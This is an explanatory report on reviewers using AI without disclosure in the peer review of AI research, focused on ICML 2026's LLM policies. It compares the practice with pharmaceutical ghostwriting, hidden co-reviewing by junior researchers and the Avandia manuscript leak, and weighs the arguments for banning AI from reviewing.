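# Undisclosed AI Use in the Peer Review of AI Research

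## How AI research is peer reviewed and where AI enters unseen

In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Much of the peer review in artificial intelligence happens at large annual conferences, where thousands of researchers read one another's papers within a few weeks. Many reviewers now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that read and write text. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. Some of this use follows the conference's rules and some breaks them, but authors and organisers often don't know about either kind. In this report, undisclosed AI use means AI help with a review that the reviewer does not report to the organisers, whether or not the rules allow it.

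In many sciences, researchers present unfinished work at conferences and publish the finished version in a journal. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the main computer science conferences instead review full papers. Researchers often rank these conferences level with journals or above. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) publishes accepted papers in its proceedings, and since 2026 it has not required authors to travel to present them. ICML also bars authors from having the same work under review elsewhere at the same time. So most of these papers have no later journal editor to catch what the conference's reviewers missed.

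### One paper at ICML 2026

Suppose a team has a paper on a new training method. The team uploads eight pages plus appendices by January 28. It leaves out names because reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. Meanwhile, reviewers "bid" on the submissions they want and feel competent to read, and the organisers match papers to people. An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends decisions. The area chair checks that the paper has four qualified reviewers. The reviewers have from February 12 to March 12 to read it.

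Each reviewer fills in a form that starts with a summary of the paper, which ICML asked reviewers to write from their own understanding. The reviewer then lists strengths and weaknesses under four headings: soundness (whether proofs and experiments support the claims), presentation, significance and originality. They score each heading from 1 to 4, recommend an outcome on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and state how confident they are. ICML also asked reviewers to check proofs and experiments and to judge how severe each flaw is, since a weakness can be a minor omission or a gap in the main argument.

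Authors can reply to the reviews starting on March 24. The reviewer may follow up, and the authors may answer once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters each time. The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper where the authors cannot see. The area chair writes a meta-review summarizing the case for accepting or rejecting the paper. ICML told area chairs to base it on the content of the reviews, not merely on the average score. More senior chairs review borderline cases and make the final decisions, which authors receive on April 30. ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions in 2026.

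Reviewers, authors and area chairs communicate almost entirely in text, and nobody watches anyone write it. At ICML 2026, each reviewer was assigned either a conservative policy that forbade all LLM use or a permissive policy that allowed it only for understanding papers and polishing text. Reviewers affirmed on a form that they had followed their assigned policy, but they did not report what they had used. ICML did not show a reviewer's policy to the authors or the area chair, so an area chair who noticed suspiciously smooth prose could not tell whether the reviewer had been allowed to polish it with an LLM. The area chairs' own instructions ruled out generative AI in any form, yet Kim and colleagues, several of whom ran the conference, describe area chairs as having had no specific guidance. Nearly half of the 160 area chairs who answered a survey had used an LLM.

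### Reviewing as a duty

Some of these reviewers are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. Every ICML 2026 submission had to name one, unless no author was qualified and available, and anyone with four or more submissions had to serve in some role. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe this as giving back for the service that authors receive. A reviewer who neglects the duty can have all of their own papers desk-rejected, which means the organisers reject them before reviewers have decided on their merits. The top quarter of reviewers receive free registration. Still, one reviewer whom Kim and colleagues surveyed wanted the work to feel less like "an unpaid tax on doing research".

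Reviewers also have an older duty to keep submissions confidential. A reviewer sees unpublished ideas in their own field, sometimes months before anyone else, and could use them or pass them on. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires the programme committee to keep manuscripts confidential to protect the authors' ideas. Reviewers may not share a submission with anyone unless the organisers approve. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot gives it to the company that runs it, which may store the text or train on it. ICML's permissive policy allowed this only with tools that do not train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it.

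The organisers did not expect to be able to enforce that condition. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) say they would trust reviewers to follow it, much as conferences have always trusted them to keep manuscripts confidential. ICML also lets authors post their work publicly before or during review, and a leak matters much less for a paper that is already online.

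### More papers than reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, when it had 17,886 reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS, another of the field's largest conferences, also grew, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), submissions rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026 while the number of reviewers rose by 18%, according to ICLR's own figures. The only available figure for ICLR 2027 is less reliable. Hiemstra (2026) reposted a screenshot of a social-media table that lists 55,972 submissions, which would be nearly triple the previous year's total.

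The number of reviewers does not grow as fast as the number of submissions because many of the new authors cannot review. ICML asked reviewers to have experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers or chairs. In natural-language processing, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) puts the May 2026 intake at about 17,000 papers, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Generative AI is partly responsible, because it lets people with little background in a field produce something that looks like a paper.

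Conference organisers have begun to ration reviews. ACL Rolling Review plans to hold a lottery for papers whose authors supply no reviewer, and ICLR warned that it would randomly desk-reject papers from authors who exceeded their quota. Journals are short of reviewers too. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal rejecting a paper unread because it had nobody to review it.

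Each reviewer at ICML 2026 had five or six papers, with no reduced loads, on top of ordinary work. One area chair, writing in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, had 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and worked weekends to handle them. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or junior academics. An LLM can produce a plausible review in minutes, so the temptation to use one is obvious.

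Kim and colleagues found that ICML reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful LLM use commonly attributed it to workload and time pressure. This evidence deserves some discount, because the reviewers were explaining their own lapses and overwork is a respectable excuse. Respondents also mentioned confusion about what the rules allowed, and some thought that reviewers use LLMs when they get papers outside their expertise. Language matters too. In the small surveys that Agarwal and colleagues ran before the conference, about 40% of respondents indicated that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. Lighter workloads would presumably reduce AI use but not come close to ending it.

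### From looking up a term to handing over the review

"Using AI to review" covers very different acts. The table sets out six, with the position of each under ICML 2026's permissive policy.

| Use | Example | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a concept | Halfway through a proof, the reviewer asks what a martingale is | Yes |
| Searching related work | The reviewer asks for earlier papers that shrink networks in a similar way | Yes |
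| Polishing text | The reviewer pastes in a finished review and asks for clearer English | Yes |
| Expanding notes | The reviewer types "baselines weak, no ablation" and asks for a paragraph | No explicit rule |
| Suggesting weaknesses | The reviewer uploads the paper and asks what is wrong with it | No |
| Writing the whole review | The reviewer uploads the paper and submits whatever comes back | No |

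Polishing produces an AI-polished review, in which a person wrote the content and an AI system edited the wording. The use in the last row of the table produces an AI-generated review, in which both the judgements and the text came from the system. The harmless uses in the table are also the most common. Among reviewers who told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM, 73.8% had used it to polish their text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to review related work. But 22.8% of those under the permissive policy had used it to expand notes, and 14.8% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses, which the policy forbade.

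ICML prohibited the "delegation of judgement and critique". Using AI to explain a term clearly doesn't do this, provided the explanation is correct. Using it to search for related work comes closer than the table suggests, because a reviewer scores originality by comparing the paper with earlier ones. If the AI system picks those papers, or overstates how much one of them overlaps with the submission, it can change the score even though the reviewer enters it.

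AI can most easily replace a reviewer's judgement when it expands their notes. A note such as "Baselines weak" is only a hunch. To turn it into a paragraph, the system has to fill in which comparisons are missing and why they matter, and the reviewer may end up signing an argument they never made. Polishing can have the same effect if the reviewer does not check that each edited sentence keeps their meaning.

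When a reviewer asks an LLM for a paper's weaknesses, the model's answer determines what the review will be about. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, complained in November 2026 that AI reviewers do not seem to distinguish a paper's limitations from its critical flaws, and that an LLM can list a hundred limitations of even the best papers ever written. Each item may be true, but ICML wanted reviewers to decide which ones matter, and a long list from an LLM can obscure that decision or replace it.

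The organisers also forbade LLM summaries, arguing that they undercut human assessment. Their reasoning seems right to me, because whoever summarises a paper chooses what is important in it. Checking whether a proof or calculation is correct is harder to classify. The policy did not mention it, and 40.7% of the permissive-policy reviewers reported using an LLM for it. A system that finds a real error has done part of the reviewer's job, and the authors are arguably better off.

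ICML's suggested workflow deals with the problem by ordering the steps. The reviewer reads the paper and can ask an LLM about the mathematics and related work, then writes the summary, strengths, weaknesses and verdict without it. The reviewer uses the LLM to edit the wording only after that. The finished review gives little sign of whether the reviewer followed this order.

### Three wrongs that people confuse

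People who complain about AI in reviewing tend to conflate breaking a rule, concealing a permitted use, and submitting a bad review. A reviewer can do any one of these without doing the other two.

A reviewer who agrees not to use an LLM and then has one correct the grammar of a careful, fair review has broken a rule, even though the paper's authors may have lost nothing. In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken their agreement to follow its conservative policy on LLM use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stressed in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

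Whether a reviewer conceals LLM use depends on what they tell other people. ICLR's 2026 rules required reviewers to disclose any LLM use, so a reviewer could use an LLM in an acceptable way and still break the rules by not disclosing it. The 2027 rules went further. According to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese-language report on complaints about the 2027 reviews, anyone who generates or edits part of a review with an LLM must submit their own original assessment and the full record of the exchange. ICML 2026 did not ask reviewers to disclose permitted polishing, so staying silent about it broke no rule, though authors might still feel misled.

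A bad review doesn't assess the paper properly. For example, it might invent a reference or miss the main result. People wrote bad reviews long before LLMs. 机器之心 collected complaints about ICLR 2027 reviews, including one that reportedly opened with a chatbot's "Certainly!" and another that asked the authors to explain what a standard deviation is. The "Certainly!" suggests LLM use. The question about standard deviation could easily have come from a tired human, or could even have been a fair request for a definition.

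AI authorship does not make a review bad. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews of journal articles better than strong human ones on every measure they could construct. ICML instructed area chairs to take a review at face value, discount it if it was poor, and not disregard it merely because a detector had flagged it.

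The four main views on the rules differ largely over which of these wrongs matters most. Supporters of a ban hold that "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines", or that any permitted use will spread until AI does the entire review. Others would allow AI help but require reviewers to report it, so that area chairs and authors know how a review was produced. Many who doubt that anyone can police the tools would leave their use unrestricted and hold reviewers answerable for the quality of what they submit. A fourth group would have the conference run an AI system itself and place its clearly labelled review beside the human ones, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did for its 2026 conference.

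## How medical ghostwriting worked and how it was exposed

Medicine had a problem with hidden authorship long before LLMs. Ghostwriting is substantial writing by someone whose contribution readers or editors do not know about. In the 1990s and 2000s, drug companies paid firms to write articles about their products, then found academics to sign them as guest authors, who are named as authors without having done the work that authorship implies. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an LLM has no product to promote. But lawsuits forced these companies to hand over their emails, drafts and meeting notes, which show in unusual detail how people hide who wrote a text.

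One of the fullest sets of documents concerns Wyeth, which made the menopause hormone pills Premarin and Prempro. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers they attributed to Prempro. About 1,500 documents came out in the lawsuits, many of them about Wyeth's dealings with the medical writing company DesignWrite. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to reconstruct how the two companies worked. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, and she took much of her evidence of ghostwriting from an unpublished manuscript by a lawyer for the women. Her selection therefore comes from one side of the litigation, though the emails and drafts are the companies' own.

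### From marketing plan to journal article

Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to discuss which articles it wanted and review draft outlines. In 2002, Wyeth's management told the planners to publish more positive articles and at least one study a month. DesignWrite offered to help choose the data, the journals and the authors.

A DesignWrite employee wrote the first draft and sent it to Wyeth. DesignWrite worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft, which went to the academic whose name would appear on the article. DesignWrite put any comments from the academic into a third draft, then helped submit the paper to a journal. Sometimes the text was ready before anyone had agreed to be its author. *Ghostwriting* (2009), by the editors of the journal PLoS Medicine, reproduces an email from November 2003 in which a DesignWrite writer thanks colleagues for approving some manuscripts,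 then complains of having "no word on authors" for one of them.

DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials of low-dose Prempro. In 1997 it was also assigned 20 review articles, which are summaries of the published research on a subject, not peer reviews. It charged $20,000 each for these at first and $25,000 later. The firm charged $10,000 to edit a manuscript that the author or another agency had written, so it priced editing separately from ghostwriting. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing, but each of them gained a publication.

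Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite worked on more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters about the Premarin family of products. Some of these may not have been ghostwritten, as the PLoS Medicine editors cautioned that the archive probably includes some papers without ghost authors.

Some academics tried to change the papers they were sent. A DesignWrite employee emailed one co-author that "we become your postdocs" and promised her complete editorial control. The co-author wrote back to ask whether she would be "more of an 'editor'" than the main writer. She found factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones in the material, and agreed to be an author only after the firm had made her many changes. Another academic tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author but failed.

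According to Fugh-Berman, authors could generally revise a draft as long as the marketing messages stayed in. When one author asked to shorten a paper on bone loss, the planners agreed on the condition that the paper still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss.

### Planned messages about breast cancer

Concern about breast cancer threatened sales of Prempro, which combines oestrogen with hormones called progestins. At a planning meeting in 2000, someone suggested an academic as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause the disease. The ghostwriter was told to explain, among other things, why progestins might not be responsible. The article came out in 2003 and argued that laboratory studies had given no physiological grounds for blaming them. A year earlier, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial in healthy women,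 had found that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

Wyeth and DesignWrite also produced a journal supplement, a separately bound publication that carries a journal's name but is rarely peer reviewed. They invited experts to a meeting in April 2001, assigned their topics and gave them a packet of reading. DesignWrite then drafted the articles from the speakers' slides. Fugh-Berman compared the planned messages with the published text, and the table gives four of her examples.

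| Planned message | Published text |
|---|---|
| Studies "fail to provide definitive evidence of causality" | Recent studies "continue the pattern of inconsistency" |
| Hormone users who get cancer have "more treatable tumors" | Even studies that find a higher risk "suggest, paradoxically, a better outcome" |
| Oestrogen after breast cancer does not seem to make it return | Hormone use by survivors does "not negatively impact patient outcomes" |
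| Tell patients that many studies show no increased risk | "Most of these studies found no increased risk" |

A doctor reading the supplement would have assumed that independent specialists had weighed the evidence and reached this view, but the company had chosen the view before the specialists spoke. An honest expert might still have written some of these sentences, since earlier studies did conflict and the supplement included the caveat that large randomised trials had not yet produced results.

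Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing education. The supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians, acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, so readers did not know who had written the articles. Fugh-Berman believes that this kind of marketing almost certainly contributed to millions of women taking hormones they did not medically need. That seems likely, but the documents cannot show how many prescriptions the articles caused.

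### The Vioxx papers

In April 2008, the medical journal JAMA published a study of articles about rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck had sold as Vioxx and later withdrew. Joseph Ross and three colleagues had found about 250 relevant documents among those Merck handed over in lawsuits about the drug's harms. According to The Rheumatologist's summary of their findings, Merck employees or hired writers often did most of the work on clinical trial reports, and the company recruited academics to appear as lead authors. For review articles, Merck came up with the idea and hired writers to produce the text, and the academics named as authors received fees that they did not fully disclose.

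Ghostwritten review articles are more troubling than ghostwritten trial reports. Merck's scientists had good reason to write up a trial Merck had run, and an outside researcher who had helped to design it or recruit patients had a real claim to authorship. A review article's author contributes little except reading, judgement and prose, so someone who signs a ghostwritten one may have contributed almost nothing.

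Ross and his colleagues had all been paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck. Merck emphasised this in a press release, which said many of the journal's statements were "false, misleading or lack context". The company said the outside researchers named as authors on its trial papers had been "intimately involved in the studies", but it didn't defend the review articles in this way. It also acknowledged that it sometimes hired outside writers to draft research reports.

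Some of the accused academics objected too. American Medical News (2008) reported that an illustration named Steven Ferris of New York University as a guest author. Ferris called the allegation that his article was ghostwritten "simply false". He and two colleagues then wrote to JAMA. *No Denying the Haunting of the Medical Literature* (2008), a blog post hostile to them, quotes their account, in which they said that one of the three alleged guest authors had conceived and designed the trial, another had enrolled 109 patients, and Ferris had served on the committee that confirmed its main results.

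By the same account, Merck's co-authors discussed the results with two of the outside researchers, drafted the paper in August 2003, and formally invited all three outside researchers to be authors in September. This timeline partly supports both sides. It is hard to call this ghostwriting, because the outside researchers had worked on the trial and the people from Merck who wrote the draft were credited as co-authors. But the draft already existed when the company formally asked the academics to be authors.

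Others said that Ross and his colleagues had made mistakes. One researcher, Hawkey, wrote that journals had independently invited four of his reviews and that he had dealt with Merck only to request information. A critic in The Rheumatologist searched the same database for another accused researcher, the sole author of a review article, and found neither the researcher's name nor the article's title. The critic had checked only a small fraction of the names, however, and had little doubt that ghostwriting was common. The documents are much better evidence that the practice existed than that every person on the list took part.

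### Why editors and reviewers missed it

Jim Szaller, a lawyer for some of the women, found the Wyeth documents during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant records. The journal PLoS Medicine and the New York Times then asked the court to make them public, and a federal judge agreed in July 2009. The Vioxx documents also came from litigation.

Some journals already had rules against ghostwriting, which required authors to state their individual contributions and name everyone who had helped write the paper. The PLoS Medicine editors admitted that people were sidestepping these rules. The journals depended on declarations from the people who had something to hide, and they had no power to demand a company's emails.

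Reviewers had even less evidence to work with. They receive a finished manuscript and can check its claims against other research, but they do not see the outline, the earlier drafts or the contract. A competent professional writer also leaves few clumsy passages to arouse suspicion. A single article that calls the evidence on breast cancer inconsistent looks like ordinary scientific caution. It takes dozens of articles with the same message to reveal a campaign, and each reviewer usually sees only one.

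Reviewers sometimes noticed that a claim was too strong. One wanted to revise a statement that there was no definitive causal link between oestrogen therapy and breast cancer. DesignWrite's ghostwriters handled the reply and refused, insisting that "this interpretation is well documented". In reply to an apparently unfavourable review, they also lectured the reviewer on what a review was for. The reviewer had found a real weakness in the paper but could not have known that a paid writer was defending it.

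Many of the articles faced less scrutiny than this. Journals usually publish commentaries without peer review and seldom send supplements to reviewers. The breast cancer supplement did have two reviewers from the journal, but one of them later signed a ghostwritten article for Wyeth.

### Students and postdocs who write their supervisors' reviews

Editors do not always know who wrote the reviews either. A journal invites a senior scientist to assess a manuscript, and the scientist passes it to a student or a postdoctoral researcher. The junior researcher may write the entire review, and the supervisor submits it under their own name. McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues screened 1,952 research articles for *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts* (2019). They found none about this practice, so they ran a survey.

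A survey received 498 responses in September 2018. Of the respondents who had contributed to a review that a journal had asked someone else to write, 44% had written a report that their supervisor edited and submitted without naming them. In answer to a separate question, 46% said they knew that a supervisor had withheld their name.

McDowell and colleagues conclude that about half of their respondents had ghostwritten a review, but that share is based only on the 374 people who answered the question about withheld names. The 171 who knew their names had been withheld were about a third of the whole sample. The survey also cannot show how common the practice is in science generally, because most respondents were postdoctoral researchers, most worked in the life sciences, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part.

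Some supervisors may have added very little. Of those asked, 17% said a supervisor had submitted their work without editing it, and another 35% did not know whether the supervisor had changed it. If the supervisor had not read the manuscript either, the editor unknowingly relied on the judgement of someone other than the expert named on the review.

Respondents accepted sharing the work of a review but objected to doing so without the editor's knowledge. Almost all (95%) thought that helping with reviews was good training, and 73% thought it ethical for an invited reviewer to involve other people. But 81% rejected the statement that ghostwriting a review for a supervisor was ethically sound.

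McDowell and colleagues asked why people who help with a peer review go unnamed. When respondents guessed at the reasons, 73% blamed journal forms that had no place for a second name. Many also suspected that supervisors either thought only the invited reviewer should do the work or feared that naming a helper would reveal a breach of confidentiality.

The survey then asked people whose names had been withheld what their supervisors had told them about it, and 73% had never discussed it. Among those who had, only 4% mentioned a practical obstacle such as a missing box. 43% had heard that reviews do not have co-authors or that their contribution was too small, and 39% that the journal barred junior reviewers or that the supervisor had not obtained the required permission to share the manuscript. One respondent's supervisor had been in a hurry and "couldn't figure out the journal's website".

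The 39% is only 30 people, but their answers suggest a problem with rules about help with reviews. A supervisor who has shared a manuscript without permission cannot name the helper without admitting to breaking the rule. McDowell and colleagues argue that such rules may therefore encourage ghostwriting. They may be right, though a supervisor could also cite a rule to excuse a habit. An editor who does not know who wrote a review cannot check that person for conflicts of interest.

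### The reviewer who faxed a paper to the drug's maker

A reviewer can also cause harm by showing a manuscript to the wrong person. On May 2, 2007, the New England Journal of Medicine sent reviewers a paper by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic. They had combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, and found it was associated with a 43% higher risk of heart attack. The journal required reviewers to acknowledge in writing that manuscripts were confidential. But on May 3, one reviewer, Steven Haffner, a diabetes specialist at the University of Texas, faxed the paper to a GSK executive.

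According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), a GSK statistician had produced an eight-page analysis by May 4 and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". More than 40 GSK executives received the paper or learned of its results. On May 8, the head of research wrote that GSK, the drug regulator and Nissen had all reached comparable conclusions about the risk. The next day, GSK began drafting "key messages" to counter the paper.

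On May 10, four people from GSK visited Nissen in Cleveland. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) reports that they knew what was in his manuscript but never hinted that they had it. Nissen distrusted the company and secretly recorded the meeting. When the journal published the paper on May 21, GSK said that it strongly disagreed with the conclusions. GSK later rejected the Senate report as unbalanced. *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (Moynihan, 2010) reports that the company also pointed to six large trials that it said showed no increase in heart attacks. Even if GSK was right about the drug, the leak was a serious breach because it gave the company more than two weeks to prepare its answer to a study that the public had not seen.

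Haffner's motive is unclear. Haffner told the journal Nature, "Why I sent it is a mystery", and told investigators for the Senate Finance Committee (2008) that nobody at GSK had asked for the paper. GSK had paid Haffner about $75,000 in consulting and speaking fees since 1999. A GSK spokeswoman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reviewer leaked data to Glaxo* (2008), said Haffner had doubts about the paper's methods and wanted technical advice, which the company decided it should not give. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript to a chatbot may want the same kind of help.

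In July 2010, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee (2010) sent the drug regulator a 2001 email in which a GSK employee described a manuscript as "ghost written for Haffner", along with a version of the manuscript that the journal Circulation published in 2002. GSK (2010) replied that the committee had released drafts and other documents out of context.

The public learned about Haffner's leak by fax from Nature and from Charles Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, who named him in the Senate in January 2008. The New England Journal of Medicine said that it would take any breach by a reviewer very seriously but handle it "as a private matter". A year earlier, it had banned another reviewer for five years for revealing a paper's findings at a medical conference. Christine Laine, an editor at the Annals of Internal Medicine, told the Inquirer that such breaches probably happen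 much more often than editors find out.

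## The case for banning AI from reviewing

A reviewer promises to keep a paper confidential and to give an honest opinion of it. Supporters of a ban believe using an LLM breaks both promises. One reviewer told Kim and colleagues, "We should not be giving our human role as scientists to LLMs." Another hoped reviewers would read their work and form an opinion unaided, and felt obliged to do the same for others. Of the ICML 2026 reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 11.8% opposed using LLMs in peer review, no matter how capable the LLMs were. The share among area chairs was 22.0%.

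### Conferences and funders with a ban

ICML prohibited reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, before it introduced its two policies. The computer vision conference ICCV also banned them that year. CVPR and ECCV, also computer vision conferences, had bans in 2026, as did AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, under its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025). NeurIPS banned LLMs in 2026 for reviews of papers on evaluations and datasets, but not in its main track. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, forbids reviewers from using AI to help with a review in any way, under its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*. Hoch (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, names Science as a journal that forbids generative AI in peer review altogether.

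Research funders acted earlier. On June 23, 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned the scientists who review its grant applications from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) also requires reviewers to sign an agreement to comply. According to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, a letter from scientists who saw "a dangerous precedent" in AI-written grant reviews probably helped to prompt the ban. The Australian Research Council announced its own ban two weeks after NIH's, having learned of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written. NIH (2026) restated its prohibition in May 2026.

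| Body | What the ban covers | Penalties, exceptions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | All LLM use by reviewers | ICML switched to two policies in 2026 but kept the ban for position papers |
| ICCV 2025, CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 | Any part of reviewing | CVPR and ECCV can desk-reject all of an offender's own papers |
| AISTATS 2026 | Reviews and area chairs' meta-reviews | AISTATS adopted a narrower rule for 2027 |
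| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets track | LLMs and AI agents | The main track ran an experiment with LLM help |
| ISCA | Any AI help with a review | The stated grounds are confidentiality and the duty to destroy copies |
| Science | Generative AI in peer review | |
| NIH | Analysing grant applications and writing critiques | Reviewers may request an exception for accessibility technology |
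| Australian Research Council | Generative AI in grant review | The ban dates from July 2023 |

### Consent and confidentiality

CVPR reminds reviewers that a submission is not a published document. Most submissions will not appear in its proceedings, so the authors will probably revise them and submit them elsewhere. Some employers also still consider the work confidential. Reviewers may not show a paper even to a colleague without permission, so it would be odd to let them upload it to a company's chatbot.

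The confidentiality argument also applies to using AI to polish a review. A draft review describes the paper's ideas, so ISCA treats pasting it into a non-confidential AI tool as disclosing the paper. ISCA also expects reviewers to destroy their copies afterwards, and nobody can easily check that a copy on a company's server is gone.

Better tools answer much of this worry. *Understanding the role of AI in Peer Review* (Hall, 2024) notes that some generative models work offline and do not violate confidentiality. An enterprise AI provider still receives the paper, but it can promise to delete it and not to train on it. Many conferences already trust an outside service, the reviewing website OpenReview, to keep their submissions. Some organisers have accepted this comparison. CoRL's *Instruction for Reviewers* bars reviewers of robotics papers only from using AI services that lack enterprise-level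 guarantees. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* similarly bars reviewers from uploading proposals to tools that the agency has not approved.

Organisers have trouble checking which tool a reviewer used. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers what type of account they had used and got answers for 333 tools. Only 16.2% were enterprise or university versions, while 59.2% were standard and 7.2% were free. A standard account could satisfy ICML's permissive policy if its owner had opted out of training, so these figures do not show how many papers leaked. A ban does not solve the problem, because a reviewer who ignores it may well use any available chatbot. An approved tool inside the reviewing website might protect more papers.

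Even if a tool is perfectly secure, an author may not want it to read the paper on a reviewer's behalf. For 29.4% of main-track papers at ICML 2026, authors required reviewers who would not use LLMs. Any of those authors who also reviewed had to be willing to do without LLMs themselves, so some other authors may have accepted LLM use on their papers only so that they could use LLMs in their own reviewing. Still, a conference can respect an author's refusal without imposing the same rule on the reviewers of every other paper, so consent is a good argument for letting authors refuse but a much weaker one for a general ban.

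### Whose judgement it is

CVPR and ECCV have a second reason for their bans, which applies even when an LLM keeps the paper private. They require comments to "faithfully represent" the reviewer's original opinions, and they call it unethical to generate comments with an LLM, even an offline one.

An area chair who asks four people to review a paper wants four opinions. If three of them consult the same model, they may repeat its mistake, and the area chair may take their agreement for strong evidence. ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that ICML reviewers named, so this could happen often. Some reviewers who avoided LLMs feared losing the variety that people from different backgrounds bring. Others feared that authors would write papers to get favorable reviews from LLMs.

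However, ECCV lets reviewers ask a colleague or student to help with a review or write one. It objects to comments that did not begin as any person's opinion. That is a serious objection to asking an LLM for a paper's weaknesses, but it hardly applies to asking what a technical term means, which the reviewer could look up in a textbook. Most researchers seem to draw this distinction. When Kim and colleagues asked which activities LLMs should be allowed to help with, assuming everyone obeyed the rules, at most 6.7% of any group answered "None". Many people who had avoided LLMs themselves would permit some use.

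A supporter of a full ban can reply that understanding and judging are hard to separate. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's account of a proof before the proof itself may check only the parts the chatbot mentioned. One respondent admitted that they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", though the change may have been an improvement.

### Learning by reviewing

Reviewing also teaches the reviewer. Survey respondents, 37.0% of whom were PhD students, mentioned getting to know a subfield and learning to write better reviews. A student who struggles through a proof gets practice they would miss if a chatbot checked it.

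But a chatbot that explains an unfamiliar method may teach the student more than they would have learned by skipping the passage. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 38.2% reported feeling more engaged in the work and 9.1% less. Reviewers can feel more engaged without learning more, though, and Kim and colleagues caution that people can overestimate the benefits of AI and that researchers do not yet understand these effects well in peer review. Even if the worry is correct, it mainly concerns the work that trainees hand over to AI, and it gives little reason to stop an experienced reviewer from correcting their grammar with an LLM.

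### Will permitted uses spread?

Some supporters of a ban might tolerate reviewers using AI to polish their writing if they believed reviewers would stop there. One respondent predicted that "any permitted use of LLMs will mentally encourage being lazy", and that reviewers would end up having the LLM do the full review.

Allowing some uses of AI could plausibly lead reviewers to forbidden ones. ICML's permissive policy let reviewers upload a paper to have it explained, and they then needed only one more prompt to ask what was wrong with it. More than a third of the permissive-policy reviewers in the survey admitted to doing something their policy forbade. The permission may not have caused this, because many of them had asked for the permissive policy and might have used LLMs in the same way under a ban. A fair test would assign the policies at random and compare how often reviewers under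 each let an LLM judge the paper for them. If the rates were equal, the argument would fail.

Organisers can also loosen their rules from year to year. Before ICML gave up its uniform ban, Agarwal and colleagues heard from senior researchers who thought such bans unrealistic and from others who stressed the damage that delegated reviews do. AISTATS allowed LLMs for language edits in 2025 and later banned them entirely. For its 2027 meeting, it again permits some LLM use, but reviewers may not delegate their judgement or generate their reviews. It has also promised every paper an official AI-generated review of its factual correctness. The rules at AISTATS have therefore not loosened steadily, as they would on a slippery slope.

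### One rule or a list of tasks

A ban is easier to remember than a list of permitted uses. A reviewer who may use an LLM for some tasks has to decide whether borderline ones, such as checking a calculation or expanding notes, are allowed. With two policies in force, a reviewer also has to know which one applies. In the ICML survey, 9.7% of reviewers said they were unsure which policy they had been under, although they answered about two months after the review period and some may not have wanted to disclose their policy.

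A ban also makes LLM wording in a review more useful as evidence. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that once a conference lets reviewers polish their reviews with LLMs, it can no longer use certain detection tools to find violations, because a review that follows the rules may also contain LLM wording. Under a ban, any LLM wording that a detector correctly identifies breaks the rule.

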